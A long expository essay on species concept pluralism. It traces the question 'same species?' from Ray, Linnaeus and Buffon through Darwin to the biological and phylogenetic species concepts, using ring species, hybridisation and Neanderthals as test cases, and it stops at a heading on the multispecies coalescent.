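# Species concept pluralism and the question "same species?"

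## The older idea of a species and what Darwin did to it

A species is the basic unit of biological classification. Biologists sort organisms into species, species into genera, and genera into families and larger groups. Governments write conservation law around species, and the idea also affects how people think of themselves, since being human, biologically speaking, means belonging to *Homo sapiens*. Yet biologists have not agreed on what a species is. *Species*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts the number of definitions prominent in the biological literature at over twenty. They classify most familiar animals the same way but differ on marginal cases. Species pluralism is the view that several of these definitions are equally legitimate and none is the single correct one. Species monists think there is one correct definition, whether or not biologists have found it yet.

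People who ask whether two animals are the same species are usually unaware of this dispute. Their question presupposes that there is one relation, being of the same species, which either holds between the two animals or does not. It also presupposes that the relation is transitive: if A is the same species as B, and B is the same species as C, then A is the same species as C. With two trivial assumptions (every animal is the same species as itself, and the order in which the animals are named doesn't matter), "same species" becomes what mathematicians call an equivalence relation. An equivalence relation always divides things into groups that do not overlap, which is why people can talk about *the* species an animal belongs to.

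Some ways of comparing animals, such as by resemblance, do not have all of these properties. In a long series, each animal may look just like its neighbour while the two at the ends look quite different. A biologist who replaces the ordinary notion of a species with a more exact one may therefore find that the replacement no longer fits the question "same species?" In this report, a translator is any person or system that knows the finer theory and must answer a question asked in the older vocabulary. A translator's answer should depend partly on what the older vocabulary meant, which is less obvious than it seems.

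### The category and the groups in it

Biologists distinguish species taxa from the species category. A species taxon is a particular group of organisms, such as *Homo sapiens* or the domestic dog, *Canis familiaris*. The species category is the class of all species taxa. A species concept defines the category by stating what makes a group of organisms a species. In *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, the anthropologist Scott Atran (1998) makes the same distinction for taxonomic ranks generally. Lions are a group of animals, whereas a rank such as species or family is a class of such groups, and he calls confusing the two a category mistake.

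The distinction between species taxa and the species category matters because doubts about one need not carry over to the other. A zoologist can be certain that lions form a real group in nature and still be unsure whether lions, dandelions and gut bacteria all count as species for the same reason. Conversely, someone with a firm definition of species may not know whether two populations of frogs are one taxon or two. The question "same species?" is more or less only about taxa when it compares a lion with a dandelion, but where naturalists dispute the boundary between two taxa, the answer may depend on which species concept the person answering has in mind.

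### Four tests that usually agree

The older idea of a species is probably best described as a set of tests. Members of a species look alike, produce fertile offspring with one another, share an origin, and breed true, meaning that their offspring keep the features that mark the group. Two horses pass every test, while a horse and an oak fail them all. As long as the tests agree, nobody has to decide which of them defines a species and which are only evidence.

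Naturalists did sometimes have to decide, and they chose differently. John Ray, an English clergyman and botanist, was compiling an inventory of plants and needed to know which differences to count. The philosopher John Wilkins reproduces Ray's answer, from the *Historia Plantarum* of 1686, in *John Ray* (2019), a post on his blog, Evolving Thoughts. Wilkins considers it the first definition of species to apply solely to living things. Ray counted the features that persist when a plant propagates from seed. Differences between plants grown from the seed of the same plant are accidental, however striking, and do not carry on into later sowings. A botanist could apply this by planting seeds and waiting to see what grew. Ray thought the same held for animals, since a bull and a cow differ a good deal yet very often have the same parents. In a passage that Wilkins quotes in *John Ray on species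 fixity and race* (2020), Ray argues that if colour were enough to separate species, a black bullock would differ in species from a white one and an Ethiopian from a European, which he thought no one of sound mind would concede.

Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish botanist who made the two-part Latin name standard, defined species by their created form. In his *Philosophia Botanica* of 1751, which Today in Science History excerpts in translation, he reasoned that there are as many species as there are different structures today, because God created a certain number of diverse forms in the beginning and these have always produced others like themselves. On this view, botanists can count species by counting structures, because structures reliably record the creation. Linnaeus later weakened this argument. In a tract of 1760, which Wilkins discusses in *Speciation* (2014), he suggested that many plants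 of one genus may have begun as a single plant and multiplied by hybridisation, and he declined to say whether the Creator had limited the number of future species at the start. He also seems to have cared about reproduction more than the 1751 passage suggests. Wilkins had earlier denied that Linnaeus had anything like a reproductive notion of species, but took this back on Evolving Thoughts because Linnaeus did not count an infertile "mule" as a species.

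The French naturalist Buffon chose fertility as his test, and he is the clearest of the three about what happens when tests conflict. In *The Ass* (1753) he observes that the ass resembles the horse more than the spaniel resembles the greyhound. But he counts spaniel and greyhound as one species because their offspring are fertile, and horse and ass as two because their offspring are barren. Buffon considers resemblance only an "accessory idea". He defines a species as a succession of individuals that renew themselves by reproduction over time, and remarks that a being that lived for ever would not make a species. He also applies the test to humans, concluding that they are a single species because people of all colours and statures can have fertile children together.

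I think it is slightly wrong to read Ray, Linnaeus and Buffon as holding three rival species concepts.

 

Each of them believed that God had made the first members of every species, and each treated his preferred test as evidence of that common origin. Ray calls descent from the seed of one plant the surest "index" of identity of species. Buffon argues that since all varieties of men can mix, they must have sprung from the same stock. If every species began with one created pair, and the lines never mixed afterwards, then "same species" means "descends from the same pair". That relation is transitive, and the question "same species?" has a definite answer for any two animals, even if nobody can find it out. When two tests disagreed, a naturalist could conclude that one of them was misleading.

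### Everyday kinds

People with no training in natural history also sort organisms into groups like these. The anthropologist Brent Berlin established the standard scheme of folk ranks, which runs from kingdom (plant, animal) through life form (tree, bird) to the generic rank (oak, robin), and then to finer divisions like white oak and swamp white oak. Atran calls the generic rank the "generic species" and argues that it is the core of every folk taxonomy. He claims that people in all cultures expect every plant or animal to belong to exactly one generic species. They place an organism they cannot name with a kind it resembles, or leave a blank slot for it until they know more. They also presume that each kind has a hidden nature that causes its typical look and behaviour, which is why a tadpole and the frog it turns into count as the same animal.

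Some of the evidence comes from *Generic Species and Basic Levels* (Atran, Estin and colleagues, 1997), which compared people raised in Michigan with Itzaj Maya of the Petén rainforest, two groups with very different experience of plants and animals. Both groups favoured the generic species when they inferred biological properties from one organism to others. Atran thinks perceived similarity cannot explain this, because the Americans favoured that level despite knowing relatively little about organisms at it.

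So the assumptions behind "same species?" may be deep habits, but the kinds to which people apply them are often not the biologist's species. *Folkbotanical classification*, a study of the Napf region of Switzerland, found 316 kinds at the generic rank in informants' plant names. Of these, 186 matched scientific genera, 110 matched species or something smaller, and 20 matched larger groups. *Folk taxonomy and indigenous names for frogs in Zululand, South Africa* reports nine one-word names for frogs, of which three correspond exactly to a scientific genus or family and the other six each cover several. Atran's explanation is that, among the organisms people notice most, a genus usually has only one species in any one place. Where that is true, people have no reason to separate genus from species.

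Critics doubt that there is a single everyday classification. According to *Alternative ways of representing Zapotec and Cuicatec folk classification of birds*, they object that people mix general and special purposes as circumstances demand, and that a kind's place relative to others depends on context. If they are right, a question about "the same kind" may have had more than one answer even before biologists considered it.

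### Did naturalists believe in essences?

According to a well-known account, naturalists before Darwin shared a single, mistaken concept of species. They thought each species had an essence, a set of properties that all of its members had and nothing else did. On this account, Darwin replaced essences with "population thinking", which treats a species as a varying population and makes no particular property necessary for membership. The biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher David Hull did much to spread this view of the history, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still gives a version of it, in which species have been paradigm cases of kinds with essences since Aristotle.

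The historian Mary Winsor argues that Mayr, Hull and the taxonomist Arthur Cain constructed this story in the twentieth century. According to Wilkins's summary of her case in *The Essentialism Story* (Evolving Thoughts, 2007), the story grew out of Mayr's hatred of Plato, Hull's reading of Karl Popper and Cain's dismissal of Aristotle, and the naturalists themselves were mostly just good observers. Linnaeus is the naturalist usually blamed for essentialism, so his case matters most. In *Linnaeus's Biology Was Not Essentialist* (2006), Winsor finds no evidence that he ever studied logic and concludes that by "essential" he meant only "taxonomically useful".

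Wilkins goes further in *"Species" in the Stanford Encyclopedia updated* (Evolving Thoughts, 2007). He says that no naturalist from Aristotle to the eighteenth century ascribes essences to organisms or species; any mention of essence concerns parts of organisms, usually those involved in generation. Philosophers did write about "species" with essences, but in logic books the word meant any kind within a larger kind. Wilkins reports that nearly every author from Locke to after Mill who discussed the matter explicitly exempted biological species. The earliest argument from essences against species change that he could find is in a Catholic manual of logic from 1895. He thinks the belief that species never change came from the piety of Ray and Linnaeus.

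The older account still has defenders. Yamamoto (2012), in *Winsor's Challenge to the "Essentialism Story" in Biology*, judges it dependable for now and objects that Winsor studied particular individuals when the claim concerns the community of biologists. That is a reasonable objection to her method, but Yamamoto also says that hardly anyone has studied the wider community, and the lack of such work does not favour Mayr and Hull either. The older account may also draw some support from Ray's description of certain differences as "accidental", the logicians' word for whatever is not essential. And if Atran is right that people everywhere presume a hidden nature in living kinds, naturalists presumably did too. But a vague belief that something inside a horse makes it a horse is very different from a definition that lists properties which all and only horses have. Winsor and Wilkins seem to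 have the stronger case on the narrower point that working naturalists did not define species by such lists.

A concept splinters when a finer theory replaces its one criterion, or one bundle of criteria, with several that can disagree. If Mayr and Hull are right, species had a single criterion, essence, which Darwin refuted, and the modern definitions compete to replace it. If the historians are right, there were always several tests, held together by a shared belief about creation, and the modern definitions look more like those old tests, each now used alone as a definition. The historians' account fits Ray and Buffon better, but it leaves open whether the old word had a definite reference.

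### Hull's argument against essences

Wilkins grants that the philosophical issues survive his criticism of the history, so one can still ask whether species have essences. Hull argued in 1965 that evolution makes this very unlikely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reasoning. An essential trait would have to occur in every member of a species for as long as the species lasts, and in no other organism in the history of life. Mutation, recombination (the reshuffling of genes between generations) and random drift can all remove a genetic trait from a later member, and one exception is enough to show that the trait was not essential. A trait that did stay universal would be no more likely to be unique to the species, because related species inherit the same genes and developmental programs from common ancestors, and unrelated species often evolve similar traits under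 similar selection, as with the opposable thumbs of primates and pandas.

Hull also argued from gradual change. In most cases one species turns into another, or splits in two, over a long period, and there is no principled place to draw the line. A definition by essence needs a sharp boundary, so species cannot be defined that way.

The argument about traits shows that a species is unlikely to have an essence, not that it cannot have one, and it concerns only features that organisms have in themselves. Some philosophers, among them Paul Griffiths, Samir Okasha and Joseph LaPorte, have proposed that the essence of a species is a relation, such as descent from a particular ancestor. No mutation can change who an animal's ancestors were, so this proposal avoids the first half of Hull's case. It does less well against the second half, because when a species splits gradually, it is unclear which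 ancestor was the first member of the new species. Still, if Hull is even roughly right, looking alike and breeding true cannot settle what a species is, though they remain useful evidence.

### What Darwin changed

According to Wilkins, Darwin never mentioned essences. He was struck that his colleagues meant different things by "species". On 24 December 1856 he wrote to his friend, the botanist J. D. Hooker, that he had been comparing definitions and found the result "really laughable". Some naturalists relied on resemblance and gave descent little weight, while others seemed to disregard resemblance and rely on the idea of creation. Some took descent as the key. Some thought sterility an unfailing test, and others thought it "not worth a farthing". He believed the trouble came "from trying to define the undefinable". These are recognisably the tests of Ray, Linnaeus and Buffon, and naturalists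 already disagreed over them three years before the *Origin of Species*.

In the *Origin*, Darwin discussed sterility at length because many naturalists hoped it would separate species from varieties, the lesser forms within a species. The test works only if crosses between species always yield sterile offspring and crosses between varieties always yield fertile ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the chapter on hybridism consists of counterexamples, and Darwin concludes that "neither sterility nor fertility affords a clear distinction between species and varieties". Buffon had already admitted that an accidental defect could make two animals of one species barren together, and Linnaeus's hybrid geraniums, if he was right about them, had become lasting species.

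Darwin's deeper reason was that he thought species and varieties arise in the same way. He compared natural selection to a pigeon fancier who picks out birds with slightly longer beaks, generation after generation, until they no longer resemble the original stock. Selection in the wild likewise drives groups apart, and the better adapted groups push their parent and sister groups to extinction. Buffon had objected to the idea that the ass descended from the horse by asking what had become of all the intermediate animals. Darwin's answer was that they died out, and that their absence is why the living groups look so distinct. In his view, no special process turns a variety into a species. He wrote that the word "species" is "arbitrarily given for the sake of convenience" to a set of individuals that closely resemble each other.

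Common descent also undid the assumption that had linked the older tests. If each species descends from its own created pair, two organisms either share an origin or they don't. If species descend from earlier species, the horse and the ass share a distant origin, and the horse and the oak share a still more distant one. Shared origin is then a matter of degree, and the other tests are no longer signs of one underlying fact. They track resemblance, heredity and the ability to interbreed, which tend to change together as groups diverge but need not change at the same rate.

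Scholars still disagree about what Darwin meant by "species". On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, he doubted the species category, seeing no real difference in kind between the groups naturalists call species and those they call varieties, but he believed that the groups themselves, the taxa, were real. In the *Origin* he says that classifying organisms in groups under groups is "not arbitrary like the grouping of the stars in constellations". The zoologist Louis Agassiz thought this incoherent and asked how species could vary if they did not exist. Evolving Thoughts' *Are species theoretical objects?* (2013) quotes Darwin's irritated response, in a letter of August 1860 to the botanist Asa Gray: "As if anyone doubted their temporary existence?" Ray and Linnaeus would not have accepted the word "temporary", at least for species as God first made them. If species are temporary, two animals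 alive today may clearly belong to one group or to two, but for an animal and its remote ancestor there may be no generation at which the answer to "same species?" changes from yes to no.

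## Species as interbreeding populations

Darwin concluded that neither sterility nor fertility clearly separates species from varieties. The biological species concept, which became the textbook standard in the twentieth century, nevertheless relies on breeding. In a 1942 book, the ornithologist Ernst Mayr defined species as "groups of actually or potentially interbreeding natural populations" that are "reproductively isolated from other such groups". The biologist Kevin de Queiroz (2005), in *Ernst Mayr and the Modern Concept of Species*, counts the discussion around this definition among the book's most enduring influences.

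Buffon had asked whether two animals could have fertile young, whereas Mayr asked whether populations exchange genes in nature. Under Mayr's definition, a sterile horse is still a horse because the population it was born into breeds with other horses. The definition also specifies "natural" populations. Some plants and animals that never mate in the wild will do so in a zoo or with a botanist's help, but those crosses do not make them one species.

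The word "potentially" in Mayr's definition covers populations that never meet. Suppose a few lizards drift to a distant island on a raft of vegetation and start breeding there. Only the sea now stops them from exchanging genes with the mainland lizards. The evolutionary geneticist Jerry Coyne uses this example in *More on species. Part 2* (2011), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, and points out that nothing biologically important changes when the lizards land. They belong to the mainland species for as long as they would still breed with mainland lizards if the two met. Reproductive isolation, unlike isolation by distance, depends on the organisms' inherited traits.

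### Barriers before and after mating

Biologists call these traits reproductive isolating barriers. Some act before mating: two groups may keep to different habitats, breed in different seasons, or court only their own kind, which Coyne describes as very common. Others act after mating but before fertilisation. The pollen of one plant may fail to grow down into the flower of another, and a female that has mated with males of both groups may use mainly the sperm of her own. If fertilisation happens, the hybrid may die early or be sterile, as mules are.

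Most reproductive barriers arise by accident, according to Coyne's companion post, *More on species. Part 1* (2011). Two populations live apart and adapt to different conditions, and eventually their genes work badly together in a hybrid, although natural selection never favoured the hybrid's sterility itself. He allows a few exceptions, such as reinforcement, in which selection favours animals that avoid mating with the other group because the hybrids do poorly. The process can begin quickly. Albert and Schluter (2005) describe a North American fruit fly that spread from hawthorn to apple trees less than 150 years ago. The apple-feeding flies have already adapted to their new host, and those that return to hawthorn do poorly.

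### Why populations stay distinct where they meet

The case for the concept rests on a problem that the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky set out at the start of *Genetics and the Origin of Species* (1937). He wanted to know why living things, which vary enormously, fall into clusters with few or no intermediates between them. For example, no unbroken series of living animals connects house cats and lions.

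Dobzhansky answered, in a paper from the same year that Coyne quotes, that groups differing in more than one gene cannot stay separate unless something prevents them from interbreeding, because sexual reproduction shuffles genes. Suppose two groups have different versions of ten genes and begin to interbreed freely in equal numbers. After enough generations, all 2^10, or 1,024, combinations of versions are about equally common. Only two of them match an original group, so roughly one sperm or egg in 500 would carry either original set. With a single gene there is nothing to shuffle, and both versions can persist in one population, which is why Dobzhansky specified more than one.

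If two related groups of sexual organisms live side by side and remain distinct in many inherited traits, some barrier must be limiting gene flow between them. Coyne thinks this makes the biological species concept the best one for explaining why a patch of forest holds blackbirds and starlings but no continuous range of birds between them. He doesn't claim it is best for every purpose, and says there is more than one "species problem". In *David Hillis on speciation* (2023), he also separates defining species from recognising them. Naturalists usually recognise species by their different appearance where they live together, but he regards the barriers as more fundamental because they explain why the difference lasts.

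Coyne counts as a barrier anything that keeps two groups distinct even when they mate, including selection against animals of intermediate form. This risks circularity, because if distinctness is the only evidence of a barrier, the barrier adds nothing as an explanation of the distinctness. The explanation is informative when biologists can find the barrier independently. Dolph Schluter and others found one between two forms of stickleback, a small fish, in the lakes of British Columbia. One form feeds near the lake bottom and the other in open water. They interbreed in the wild, but the hybrids forage less efficiently than either parent form and leave few offspring. Even so, Coyne reports that most researchers, Schluter included, call the two "incipient species" or forms of one species.

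### The ring of greenish warblers

The greenish warbler, *Phylloscopus trochiloides*, is a small songbird that breeds in the forests around the Tibetan Plateau. In the 1930s the ornithologist Claud Ticehurst noticed that two forms occur in central Siberia, north of the plateau, with no intermediates there. A chain of populations, each grading into the next, connects the two forms around the plateau's southern side. The usual explanation is that the birds spread north from southern Asia along both sides of the plateau, and their songs diverged as they went. By the time the two branches met in Siberia, females of one form no longer responded to the songs of the other's males. Biologists call this arrangement a ring species.

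Ticehurst's names for the five populations in the ring, going round from west Siberia to east Siberia, are *viridanus*, *ludlowi*, *trochiloides*, *obscuratus* and *plumbeitarsus*. If "same species" simply means "interbreeds with", then *viridanus* and *ludlowi* are the same species, and so are *ludlowi* and *trochiloides*, because each pair interbreeds. If the relation is also transitive, *viridanus* and *trochiloides* must be the same species, although they live too far apart to mate. The same reasoning extends through *obscuratus* to *plumbeitarsus*, so *viridanus* and *plumbeitarsus* must be the same species. But these two meet in Siberia and, on the classic description, don't interbreed, so they are different species. This contradiction shows that "interbreeds with" is not transitive, and it cannot be the relation that people have in mind when they ask "same species?"

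Mayr's definition refers to groups, but this does not remove the difficulty. The whole ring is a group of interbreeding populations, yet it contains two populations that are reproductively isolated from each other. A taxonomist could call the ring one species because genes can travel all the way round it. The answers to "same species?" are then consistent, but two birds that live in the same Siberian forest without interbreeding count as one species. Splitting the ring into two species would mean separating neighbours that do interbreed. Coyne, in *There are no ring species* (2014), calls the choice between one species and two "a judgment call".

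He compares the ring to dogs. A Chihuahua and a Great Dane alone in a kennel would produce no hybrids, but a kennel with every breed would eventually produce mongrels carrying the genes of both. Whether two populations exchange genes can therefore depend on which other populations exist. If the southern warblers died out, the Siberian birds would indisputably be two species, even though no bird in Siberia had changed. Darwin similarly argued that living groups look distinct because the intermediates have died out.

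### What the genomes showed

For years the warbler was the best example of a ring species. In *Speciation in a ring* (2001), Darren Irwin and colleagues used it to reconstruct how one species becomes two, treating differences across space as a record of change over time. Other textbook examples had already failed. *Ensatina*, a Californian salamander with seven subspecies around the dry Central Valley, has sharp genetic breaks between some neighbouring populations, which suggests that they were once cut off from each other. According to Coyne, the gulls that encircle the Arctic also failed genetic tests.

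Miguel Alcaide, Irwin and colleagues then examined the warblers' whole genomes in *Genomic divergence in a ring species complex* (2014). They found that gene flow had broken down in the past at more than one place around the ring. Populations had been separated for substantial periods in the north, and also in the western Himalayas, where they now hybridise extensively. The two Siberian forms had occasionally interbred and exchanged a little DNA without blending, which led the researchers to suggest that selection removes most of the exchanged DNA.

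Coyne concluded that no good ring species remain. Irwin disagreed, and in a University of British Columbia release, *Researchers remap the epic evolution of a 'ring species' through central Asia* (2014), he said the warbler still has the central features of one. They are mostly using different definitions. The strictest definition, described in *A Spatial Framework for Understanding Population Structure and Admixture*, requires that genes flowed around the plateau without interruption throughout the birds' expansion. The warbler almost certainly fails that test, so it is poor evidence that one species can split in two without any geographical separation. Irwin's looser definition requires only two mostly distinct populations and a graded chain between them today. The contradiction in answering "same species?" depends only on this present pattern, however it arose.

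The present pattern is also more complicated than the classic description. Irwin, Bensch and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution and Dispersal of Large Haploblocks in a Superspecies*, compared 257 birds at about a million sites in the genome. Among 93 birds from the Siberian contact area, they found one recent hybrid, the offspring of a half-and-half hybrid and an eastern bird. This male sang a mixed song and had survived a migration to southern Asia and back. About half of the eastern birds (34 of 69) also carried one to three blocks of western DNA in the twelve regions the researchers examined, while the western birds showed no eastern DNA. In the western Himalayas, by contrast, the populations have interbred and backcrossed for many generations. The birds' range has a gap in the east, which Coyne attributes to recent deforestation, so the evidence that neighbours breed there comes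 from shared DNA and not from a continuous chain of birds.

Neighbours exchange genes much more freely than the ends do, so it is slightly wrong to say that neighbours breed and the ends do not. Irwin and colleagues still consider the Siberian forms "best described as distinct species where they are in geographic contact". That wording avoids the contradiction by limiting the answer to a place, but the ordinary question has no such limit.

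### Populations that never meet and organisms without sex

Many related populations, such as Coyne's example of the elk of North America and the red deer of Europe, never come into contact. Zoos can cross such populations, and if the hybrids die or are sterile, as with Indian and African elephants, the parents are almost certainly different species. Fertile hybrids leave the question open, because captivity may remove barriers that would operate in the wild, such as preferences for different habitats or courtship. In *What is a species, and what is not?*, Mayr listed lack of information about the mating potential of isolated populations as one of the major difficulties in drawing the boundaries of species taxa.

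When populations don't meet, there may still be a fact about whether they would interbreed if they did, even if nobody knows it. But the outcome could depend on the conditions. Animals might interbreed when mates are scarce but not when they are plentiful, or in a disturbed habitat but not in an intact one. Whether two populations are "potentially" interbreeding has a definite answer only if the outcome is the same in all these conditions.

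The definition does not apply to organisms that reproduce without sex. Many dandelions set seed without fertilisation, so each plant's line is cut off from every other. Taken literally, the definition would make either every such line a separate species or none of them a species. Coyne accepts that the concept does not extend to asexual organisms, but replies that it explains why sexual organisms form discrete groups. Bacteria complicate matters further because they exchange genes without reproducing sexually.

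Coyne and his co-author Allen Orr consider it unresolved whether asexual organisms form distinct clusters. If they do, Coyne says, reproductive isolation is not the cause. Whatever keeps those clusters apart might also help keep clusters of sexually reproducing plants and animals apart, in which case barriers to breeding would be only part of the answer to Dobzhansky's question.

### Species that hybridise

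Hybridisation between recognised species is common. The most widely cited estimate, from James Mallet's *Hybridization as an invasion of the genome* (2005), is that at least 25 per cent of plant species and 10 per cent of animal species hybridise with another species, and most of these are young species. Records are better for birds, and *The Avian Hybrids Project*, by Jente Ottenburghs and colleagues (2015), reports that about 16 per cent of bird species are known to have hybridised in the wild. These figures include any species that hybridises at all, even if few individuals do, so a high percentage is compatible with very little gene flow in most of the species counted.

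Gene flow between species is sometimes considerable. *Trait Variation and Spatiotemporal Dynamics across Avian Secondary Contact Zones* reports that about 10 per cent of individuals descend from recent hybrids where the ranges of two small songbirds, the common chiffchaff and the Iberian chiffchaff, meet. Botanists often cite oaks as a group whose species exchange many genes, but Coyne considers this grossly exaggerated. He says much of the evidence came from the small genomes in mitochondria and chloroplasts, which cross between species far more easily than the DNA in the cell nucleus. He also argues that if plants really hybridised profusely with their neighbours, the groups would blur into one variable population, and since they stay distinct, something must be wrong with the hybrids. Dobzhansky's argument supports Coyne to the extent that some barrier must exist, but that barrier need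 not be nearly complete, because strong selection can maintain differences in particular genes while the rest of the genome mixes.

### Neanderthals and modern humans

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. Richard Green and colleagues (2010), in *A Draft Sequence of the Neandertal Genome*, estimated that between 1 and 4 per cent of the DNA of people outside Africa came from Neanderthals, and later estimates are close to 2 per cent. Qiaomei Fu and colleagues (2015) found more direct evidence of interbreeding in a human jawbone from Romania, roughly 40,000 years old. Between 6 and 9 per cent of its DNA was Neanderthal, in stretches so long that the person must have had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations earlier. So at least some hybrids and their descendants were fertile.

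Genetic evidence also suggests that hybrids were less fertile than other people. *The genomic landscape of Neanderthal ancestry in present-day humans* (Sankararaman et al., 2014) reports that Neanderthal DNA is scarcest near genes, especially those most active in the testes, and is about a fifth as common on the X chromosome as elsewhere. In many animals, the X chromosome is rich in genes that make male hybrids sterile, so the researchers inferred that some Neanderthal genes reduced male fertility when combined with modern human genes.

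The inference that hybrids were less fertile is plausible but indirect. Neanderthal populations were small, and small populations accumulate mildly harmful mutations. Selection would later have removed these from the larger human population even if the hybrids had been fully fertile. That could explain the shortage of Neanderthal ancestry near genes, though it is less clear that it explains the pattern in the testes. Alternatively, most of the matings may have been between Neanderthal men and modern women, which would reduce Neanderthal ancestry on the X because fathers pass no X chromosome to their sons. But a single episode of such mixing would leave Neanderthal ancestry on the X at two thirds of its level elsewhere, well above the observed fifth.

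Specialists who accept all of this still classify Neanderthals differently. Those who give most weight to fertile descendants, such as the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, include them in *Homo sapiens*. Others, such as Chris Stringer, keep *Homo neanderthalensis* as a separate species because of the skeleton. Katerina Harvati and colleagues (2004) found that Neanderthal skulls differ from modern ones at least as much as the skulls of closely related primate species differ from each other. Part of the disagreement is about which concept to use, but the biological species concept alone does not settle the matter, because a small amount of successful interbreeding is compatible with either answer. Ornithologists treat the Siberian warblers as two species although about half of the eastern birds carry western DNA. By that standard, Neanderthal DNA in living people is not enough to make Neanderthals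 and modern humans one species. It would help to know how often meetings between the two groups produced fertile children, but nobody does.

### Isolation as a matter of degree

Coyne and Orr reply in *Speciation* (2004) that distinct species need substantial but not complete reproductive isolation. Their version of the biological species concept deals with much of the trouble over hybrids, since an occasional backcross no longer makes two species count as one. It also fits how biologists measure isolation. Albert and Schluter reproduce a study of campions, a group of wildflowers, that scored pairs of species from 0 (no isolation) to 1 (complete isolation). The score combined the proportion of failed pollinations with the proportion of infertile pollen in the hybrids. Butlin and Stankowski also defend the biological species concept in *Is it time to abandon the biological species concept?*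 (2020).

A matter of degree can support a yes or no answer. Adulthood comes gradually, but a person of forty is an adult and a child of four is not. A lion and a dandelion score 1 on any sensible index of reproductive isolation, and two herds of zebra on the same plain score close to 0. Pairs in between need a threshold, and the choice of threshold matters less if there are few such pairs. Whether there are few is an empirical question, and a review of *Speciation* in American Scientist quotes Coyne and Orr's admission that "we lack the rigorous studies needed to convince skeptics that nature is discontinuous".

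A threshold for reproductive isolation also fails to restore transitivity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each population in a ring has an isolation score of 0.3 with its neighbours and that the two ends score 0.97 with each other. If populations scoring below the threshold count as the same species, any threshold between 0.3 and 0.97 makes neighbours the same species but the ends different species, which is the original contradiction. A threshold of 0.2 makes every population a separate species, and one of 0.99 makes the entire ring a single species. Measuring isolation more precisely would therefore not help.

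The warblers also raise a doubt about whether "A is the same species as B" always implies "B is the same species as A". DNA passes from the western Siberian birds to the eastern ones but apparently not back, so the western form is the more isolated of the two. Biologists have to choose how to combine the two directions, for example by averaging them or counting only the larger flow. A birdwatcher in central Siberia who asks whether the two local warblers are the same species can reasonably be told no, while one in the western Himalayas who asks about neighbouring populations can reasonably be told yes. Each answer is right about the birds in question, but no division of the whole ring into species agrees with every such answer.

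## Species as branches on the tree of descent

Phylogenetic species concepts define species as the smallest distinct branches of the tree of descent. They rely on ancestry because it cannot change, whereas gene flow between two populations of warblers, for example, can start or stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these concepts come in several versions that share the idea of a species as a group of organisms bound by a unique ancestry.

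Part of the motivation is Hull's view that each species is a single lineage with organisms as its parts. An organism then belongs to a species because of its place in the lineage, whatever it looks like. The encyclopedia compares this to family membership, since a boy's best friend may look just like him without being a relative.

Defining species by descent also has practical advantages. Dandelions that set seed without fertilisation have ancestors, so these definitions cover them. A zoologist comparing North American elk with European red deer need not guess whether the two would mate if they met. Supporters also argue that interbreeding is a poor guide to how closely populations are related. Two populations may be able to interbreed only because both have kept the courtship behaviour of a distant ancestor, while a closer relative of one of them has changed its courtship and breeds with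 neither.

### Two definitions on one tree

In 1983 the ornithologist Joel Cracraft defined a species as the "smallest diagnosable cluster of individual organisms" connected by ancestry and descent. A group is diagnosable if it has a fixed character, meaning a feature or combination of features that all its members have (allowing for age and sex) and no outsider has. The botanists Brent Mishler and Michael Donoghue had argued in 1982 that species should be monophyletic, meaning that each consists of an ancestor and all its descendants.

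These two descriptions can pick out different groups, even on a very small tree. Suppose a finch lives along a coast in three populations, A, B and C. A few birds from A colonise an island and found a new population, X. The island birds evolve red caps, while all the mainland birds keep the brown cap of their common ancestor.

```
-----+-------------------- C   brown cap
     |
     +-----+-------------- B   brown cap
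           |
           +-----+-------- A   brown cap
                 |
                 +-------- X   red cap (island)
```

Cracraft's definition gives two species, because cap colour separates the island birds from the rest and nothing separates the mainland birds from one another. Mishler and Donoghue's definition rules out that division. The most recent common ancestor of A, B and C was also an ancestor of X, so the mainland birds alone are not all of its descendants. Either all four populations make up one species, or a taxonomist has to divide the mainland birds. If each population is a separate branch, the smallest monophyletic groups are the four populations.

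Under Cracraft's definition, a finch from A and a finch from C are the same species. If species must be monophyletic, they are the same species only if that species also includes the red-capped island birds.

Both definitions also make the smallest group hard to identify. A taxonomist judges from a sample whether a character is fixed. If one bird in twenty lacks the red cap, a sample of twenty will still consist entirely of red-capped birds about a third of the time. Since small isolated populations lose variation by chance, a biologist with enough DNA could probably find some fixed difference in almost any of them. Monophyletic groups contain smaller monophyletic groups, and the tree doesn't show where to stop dividing them. Mishler and Donoghue accepted that the stopping point might depend on different considerations in different organisms, such as interbreeding in one group and ecology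 in another.

In 1995, David Baum and Kerry Shaw developed a third version that uses the genealogies of genes. It requires all members of a species to be more closely related to each other than to any organism outside the species. This is hard to apply because an animal's genes do not all have the same history.

### Why genes in the same animal have different trees

When geneticists trace a copy of a gene from each of two animals back through the generations, the two lines eventually meet at the same ancestral copy. They call this coalescence. In a population of N breeding animals, it takes 2N generations on average, but the time varies widely from gene to gene because it depends on chance.

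Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas illustrate the consequence. The gorilla lineage branched off first, and the human and chimpanzee lineages separated later. At many places in the genome, the human and chimpanzee copies coalesce between these two splits, so the gene's tree matches the species tree. At other places, the two copies are still separate in the older population that was also ancestral to gorillas. Any two of the three copies are then equally likely to coalesce first, so two times out of three the gene's tree puts the gorilla next to the human or the chimpanzee, even without hybridisation. When Aylwyn Scally and colleagues published the gorilla genome in 2012, they reported this mismatch in about 30 per cent of it.

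Hybridisation can also make a species look like an ancestral group with one branch removed. The mitochondrial DNA of polar bears falls within the range of brown bears' and is closest to that of bears on a few Alaskan islands. That suggests brown bears are such a group, like the mainland finches. But Frank Hailer and colleagues (2012) examined nuclear DNA and found that polar bears are an old, separate branch. The two species probably interbred long ago, and mitochondria crossed between them. Alan Whittemore and Barbara Schaal (1991) found a similar pattern in North American oaks. Oaks of different species growing in the same place often share a type of chloroplast DNA that they do not share with trees of their own species growing farther away.

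Anyone who defines species by gene genealogies has to decide how many genes must agree. Requiring all of them to agree is too strict, because *Homo sapiens* would not count as a species. Some human versions of the HLA genes, which help the immune system recognise infections, are more closely related to chimpanzee versions than to other human versions.

### Delimiting species with the multispecies coalescent

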